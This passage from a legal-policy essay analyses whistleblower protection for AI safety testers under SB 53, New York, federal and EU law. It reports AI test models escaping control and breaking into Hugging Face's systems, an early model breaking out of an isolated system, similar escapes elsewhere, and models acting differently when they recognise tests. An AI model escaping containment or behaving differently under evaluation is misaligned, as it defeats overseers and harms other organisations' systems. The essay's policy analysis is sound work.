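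A combined rule might forbid employers from punishing a worker who tells a manager, a designated public office or an evaluator working with the company about a serious risk to the public. The worker would have to identify evidence from which a reasonable person with the same expertise could conclude that the risk exists, and explain how that evidence connects to the harm. A court would accept a lower probability when the harm was worse, and would not treat an unknown probability as zero.

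The table applies this test and the existing laws to the four kinds of evidence. In the New York, federal and European rows, the tester is assumed to work under those laws and report to a recipient those laws allow. The entries are predictions, because no court has decided a case like this one.

| Standard | Hunch | Trend | Partial test | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Only if the company promised tests | Only if the company promised tests | Only if the company promised a complete test | Only if the company broke its framework or misreported the result |
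| California, SB 53's danger provision | No | Probably not | Close call | Probably |
| Federal civil servants, *Chambers* factors | No | Probably not | Close call | Probably |
| New York, general whistleblower law | No | Probably not | Probably | Very probably |
| EU, AI Act with the Whistleblower Directive | The missing tests, but not the hunch | The missing tests, but not the trend | Probably | Close call |
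| Credible risk | No | Close call | Yes | Yes |

The rules that depend on a breach give the strangest results, because protection doesn't depend on how strong the evidence of danger is. If a large developer's safety framework promises biology tests before release and the company skips them, it breaks SB 53, and a tester can report the breach under section 1102.5 even with only a hunch that the model is dangerous. If the company ran every test it promised and described the results honestly, a tester with a full set of alarming results can't report them under that section. A tester would also be safer reporting after the company had decided to release, because section 1102.5 doesn't expressly cover future violations.

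European law follows a similar pattern but depends less on the company's promises, because the AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. Releasing a model with no biology tests, or with tests of only two stages, would probably breach that duty. The worker's case is harder if the company ran the full test, because it has then done its evaluation. The worker would have to argue that the company did too little to reduce the risk, and the company would answer that its safeguards were adequate.

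The partial test is a close call under SB 53 because the company can argue that help with two of five stages doesn't produce a weapon. The Act's wording favors the tester on this point, since it refers to expert-level "assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon and doesn't require the model to supply every step. The tester would still have to meet the 50-person threshold, so the written explanation of who could use the help would be very important. That explanation would also have to address the Act's exclusion for information that people can easily find elsewhere.

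The partial test describes a particular model and a particular failure, so it should be specific enough under *Chambers*. The employer's best argument would be that the harm depends on what a stranger decides to do, which was Judge Mayer's objection to the police chief's warnings about crime. New York's law uses the same words about danger. The state's judges could well find *Chambers* persuasive, but they don't have to follow it, so the table gives the New York tester slightly better odds.

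A trend is weaker evidence than a test, but stronger than it first appears. Crosby, a Hughes Aircraft employee, lost his case because he predicted a fault in a program that nobody had begun to write. The new model already exists, so the tester is inferring whether it has the dangerous ability now. A court might accept that inference if the same method had correctly predicted the last two models' scores. With only three scores and no such record, the employer could reasonably argue that the trend might level off before 80%.

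No standard in the table protects a warning based only on a hunch that a model is clever. A covered employee could still send it through SB 53's anonymous channel, but would have no retaliation claim under the Act. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act might go further, because its wording requires only a good-faith belief. But the danger must still be substantial and specific, and the hunch doesn't identify such a danger.

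### Where the numbers separate the standards

The comparison so far has varied the evidence for a risk of fixed size. The next table varies the size of the risk and assumes that the tester has good evidence for each estimate. It applies the British requirement that harm be more likely than not, SB 53's threshold of 50 people, and a threshold of ten expected deaths, which only illustrates how a sliding scale might work.

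| Risk | Expected deaths | More likely than not | More than 50 people | At least 10 expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of 10,000 deaths | 100 | Fails | Passes, if 1% is material | Passes |
| 90% chance of 40 deaths | 36 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 5% chance of 60 deaths | 3 | Fails | Passes, if 5% is material | Fails |
| 60% chance of 10 deaths | 6 | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The 1% risk has nearly three times the expected deaths of the 90% risk, but it fails the British test and might fail under *Chambers*, where a judge could call it improbable. Almost any judge would find the 90% risk likely enough, but SB 53's danger provision doesn't cover it. The Institute for Law & AI similarly notes that, on the Act's wording, a risk of 49 deaths is not bad enough to report to the government. SB 53 might cover the 5% chance of 60 deaths, which has the fewest expected deaths in the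 table.

In practice, SB 53's threshold is less sharp, because nobody can predict an attack's toll that exactly. For example, an attack might be most likely to kill 40 people but have a one-in-ten chance of killing 500. If the attack is 90% likely to happen, there is a 9% chance that the toll will pass 50, and the tester can report that chance as the catastrophic risk. Serious injuries also count, so 40 deaths and 11 serious injuries are enough. The tester's protection may therefore depend on writing "probably about 40 deaths, possibly several hundred" rather than "about 40 deaths". For an infectious disease, the wider estimate also reflects the uncertainty better.

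The threshold of ten expected deaths would exclude any danger to fewer than ten people. A danger to 10,000 people would meet it at a probability of 0.1%, and a danger to 40 people at 25%, but a danger to five people would fail even if their deaths were certain. A legislature that adopted a sliding scale would have to keep the ordinary danger standard as well, so that workers could still report serious hazards to small groups.

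### Weaknesses of the credible-risk test

A sliding scale can protect almost any claim if the harm is large enough. Suppose an employee says there is a one-in-a-million chance that a model will kill everyone alive. With 8 billion people, that is 8,000 expected deaths, 80 times the figure for the 1% risk in the table. The employee could have invented the probability, and the employer could not disprove it. A court could require evidence for every step of the route to harm. It could also count no more than 10,000 deaths from any one risk. If protection required ten expected deaths, a warning would then need a probability of at least 0.1%. The cap would be arbitrary, but without something like it the test would set no minimum probability.

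The requirement to explain a route to harm has the opposite weakness: it excludes people who have seen something strange but cannot yet say why it matters. For example, an employee might notice that a model behaves differently when it seems to recognize a test. The employee has good evidence of the behavior but cannot explain how it would hurt anyone, and it may be a harmless quirk or the most important fact about the model. SB 53's good-faith internal channel would suit this employee better if the law also forbade the company to punish people for using it.

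A written explanation of how a capability could cause harm may itself be dangerous. To persuade an official that a model's help with a pathogen matters, the tester may want to explain which steps were hardest and how the model solved them, and that explanation would be useful to anyone who stole it. The tester could leave the details for a later meeting, but only if the office has a secure way to receive them.

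Outcomes would also be somewhat less predictable for employers, and judges would have little guidance, because the test takes its rules from laws written for other purposes. In *Ethyl*, for example, the court deferred to an agency that had its own scientists, but a judge in a retaliation case would often have only the two sides' experts to rely on.

However, the test requires very little of the government. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy, in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. A government can protect a warning without committing to either course.

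### What makes a belief reasonable before a full test

Except for those based on good faith, all standards that protect warnings of danger depend on whether the tester's belief was reasonable. For an untested capability, the best evidence that it was reasonable is usually an evaluation result, even a partial one. A tester who has a result should also know what it doesn't cover.

Tests can understate what a model can do. If 300 attempts to get round a safeguard all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, about 100 of 10,000 people who each tried once might succeed. Users also have more time than testers, and may find better prompts or connect the model to better tools. For a warning to be reasonable, the tester needs to identify a particular gap in the testing, such as stopping the model after an hour when customers can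 run it for days. The general point that tests miss things is not enough, because it applies to every model.

Tests can also overstate the danger, since answering questions about biology is easier than doing laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a laboratory and found that help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The managers in the full-test example could cite this kind of evidence, and a tester who ignored it would look careless under the disinterested-observer test.

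But the trial does not make such a warning unreasonable. It tested novices, so it is weak evidence about whether AI could help a trained biologist with one difficult step. Its finding of "no significant difference" does not prove that there was no effect. The models it tested were also more than a year old by late 2026, when AI could do much more. A tester who explained these limits would be in a better position than one who had never heard of the trial. The trial would count much more against someone who read it and still warned that a mid-2025 model lets any amateur make a virus.

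A company's own thresholds are useful evidence because the company chose them. If it has written that a model scoring above 80% needs stricter safeguards, it can hardly argue that no reasonable person would worry about a score of 85%. Companies can change their thresholds, however. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that four leading developers had weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain red lines. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A tester could still cite the old threshold as evidence of what the company's experts recently thought dangerous.

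The wording of a framework may also be unclear. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and called the relevant language in its framework ambiguous, according to Nolan (2026). In September, a watchdog called the Midas Project said that OpenAI had not published promised assessments of risks including loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Ambiguity makes it harder for the state to prove a violation, but it should help a whistleblower, who has to show only that a reasonable person could have read the promise the same way.

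Disagreement among experts helps a tester less than one might expect, as an example from November 2026 shows. Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the company's higher biology threshold, for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, for non-novel weapons, according to Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgment on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

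An Anthropic employee who shared Mowshowitz's doubt and reported it to an official would probably not be protected for reporting a danger. The doubt is not specific enough, because it concerns tests in general and models that may not exist yet. The warning would be specific if the employee could identify a flaw in the tests of Mythos 5.2 that hid an ability the model already has. The doubt also weakens warnings based on trends, because extending a trend from earlier scores assumes that ability will not jump.

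A warning about weapons that are not novel would be in a much stronger position, since the company itself treats the earlier model as having that ability. The dispute would then be over whether the company's safeguards were good enough, and the employee would need evidence that they had failed.

### Before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped the company's control and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited, but that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

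*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* article republished by Business Standard, reports that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The workers said the company added no security measures. The article describes no retaliation, but the case raises the question of how the law would have treated the employees if OpenAI had fired them for the emails.

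Section 1102.5 would have covered a report to executives, because they have authority over the problem, but the employees would also have needed a violation to report. Computer-crime law is not a promising source, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access and nobody has suggested that OpenAI meant its models to attack Hugging Face. KQED did quote an expert at the Future of Life Institute who thought a foreign state that broke into a company this way would probably have violated the act. A breach of SB 53 is more plausible, because a large developer's framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI had promised monitoring that it did not carry out, the employees could have reported the broken promise.

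SB 53's danger provision would have been much harder to use, because few employees could have shown grounds to fear harm on the scale it requires. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the Act, according to the news site Mission Local. That does not determine whether the Act would have protected a whistleblower, because the reporting duty mostly concerns harm that has already happened. The Institute for Law & AI had criticized the Act for not protecting people who warn of the risk of a critical safety incident, even through internal channels.

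Under New York's law or the federal standard, the warning would probably have been specific enough, because it concerned a particular practice at a particular company and the tests were already under way. But a court might not have considered an intrusion into a company's computers a danger to "public health or safety", since it harms the company's property and perhaps its customers' privacy. An employee who predicted exactly what happened could therefore have had a weaker claim than one who predicted an attack on a hospital. European law would not have helped either, because the Whistleblower Directive did not apply to breaches of the AI Act until August 2.

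The outcome under the credible-risk test would have depended on what evidence the employees could show. They had at least one precedent. KQED reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos had broken out of an isolated system in April when a researcher challenged it to. Mission Local reported that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. An employee who knew about that activity, and knew that nobody was watching the tests closely, would have had real evidence and could have described a short chain of events leading to harm. A complaint sent before May about monitoring alone could have gone either way. Outsiders cannot tell who could see which signs, because the independent investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

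These answers would be the same if the tests had ended without an incident, but the incident makes the next warning easier to support. Constantin reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and Koch and two co-authors list later discoveries involving an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. An employee who now warns that a poorly monitored model could reach a public service can cite cases where models have done so.

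Even if the law protected the emails, OpenAI could probably punish the employees for talking to the *Times*, because California's protections do not cover disclosures to the press.

According to Constantin, OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. If that had been the law in the spring, the two employees would have been reporting a violation, and section 1102.5 could have protected them.
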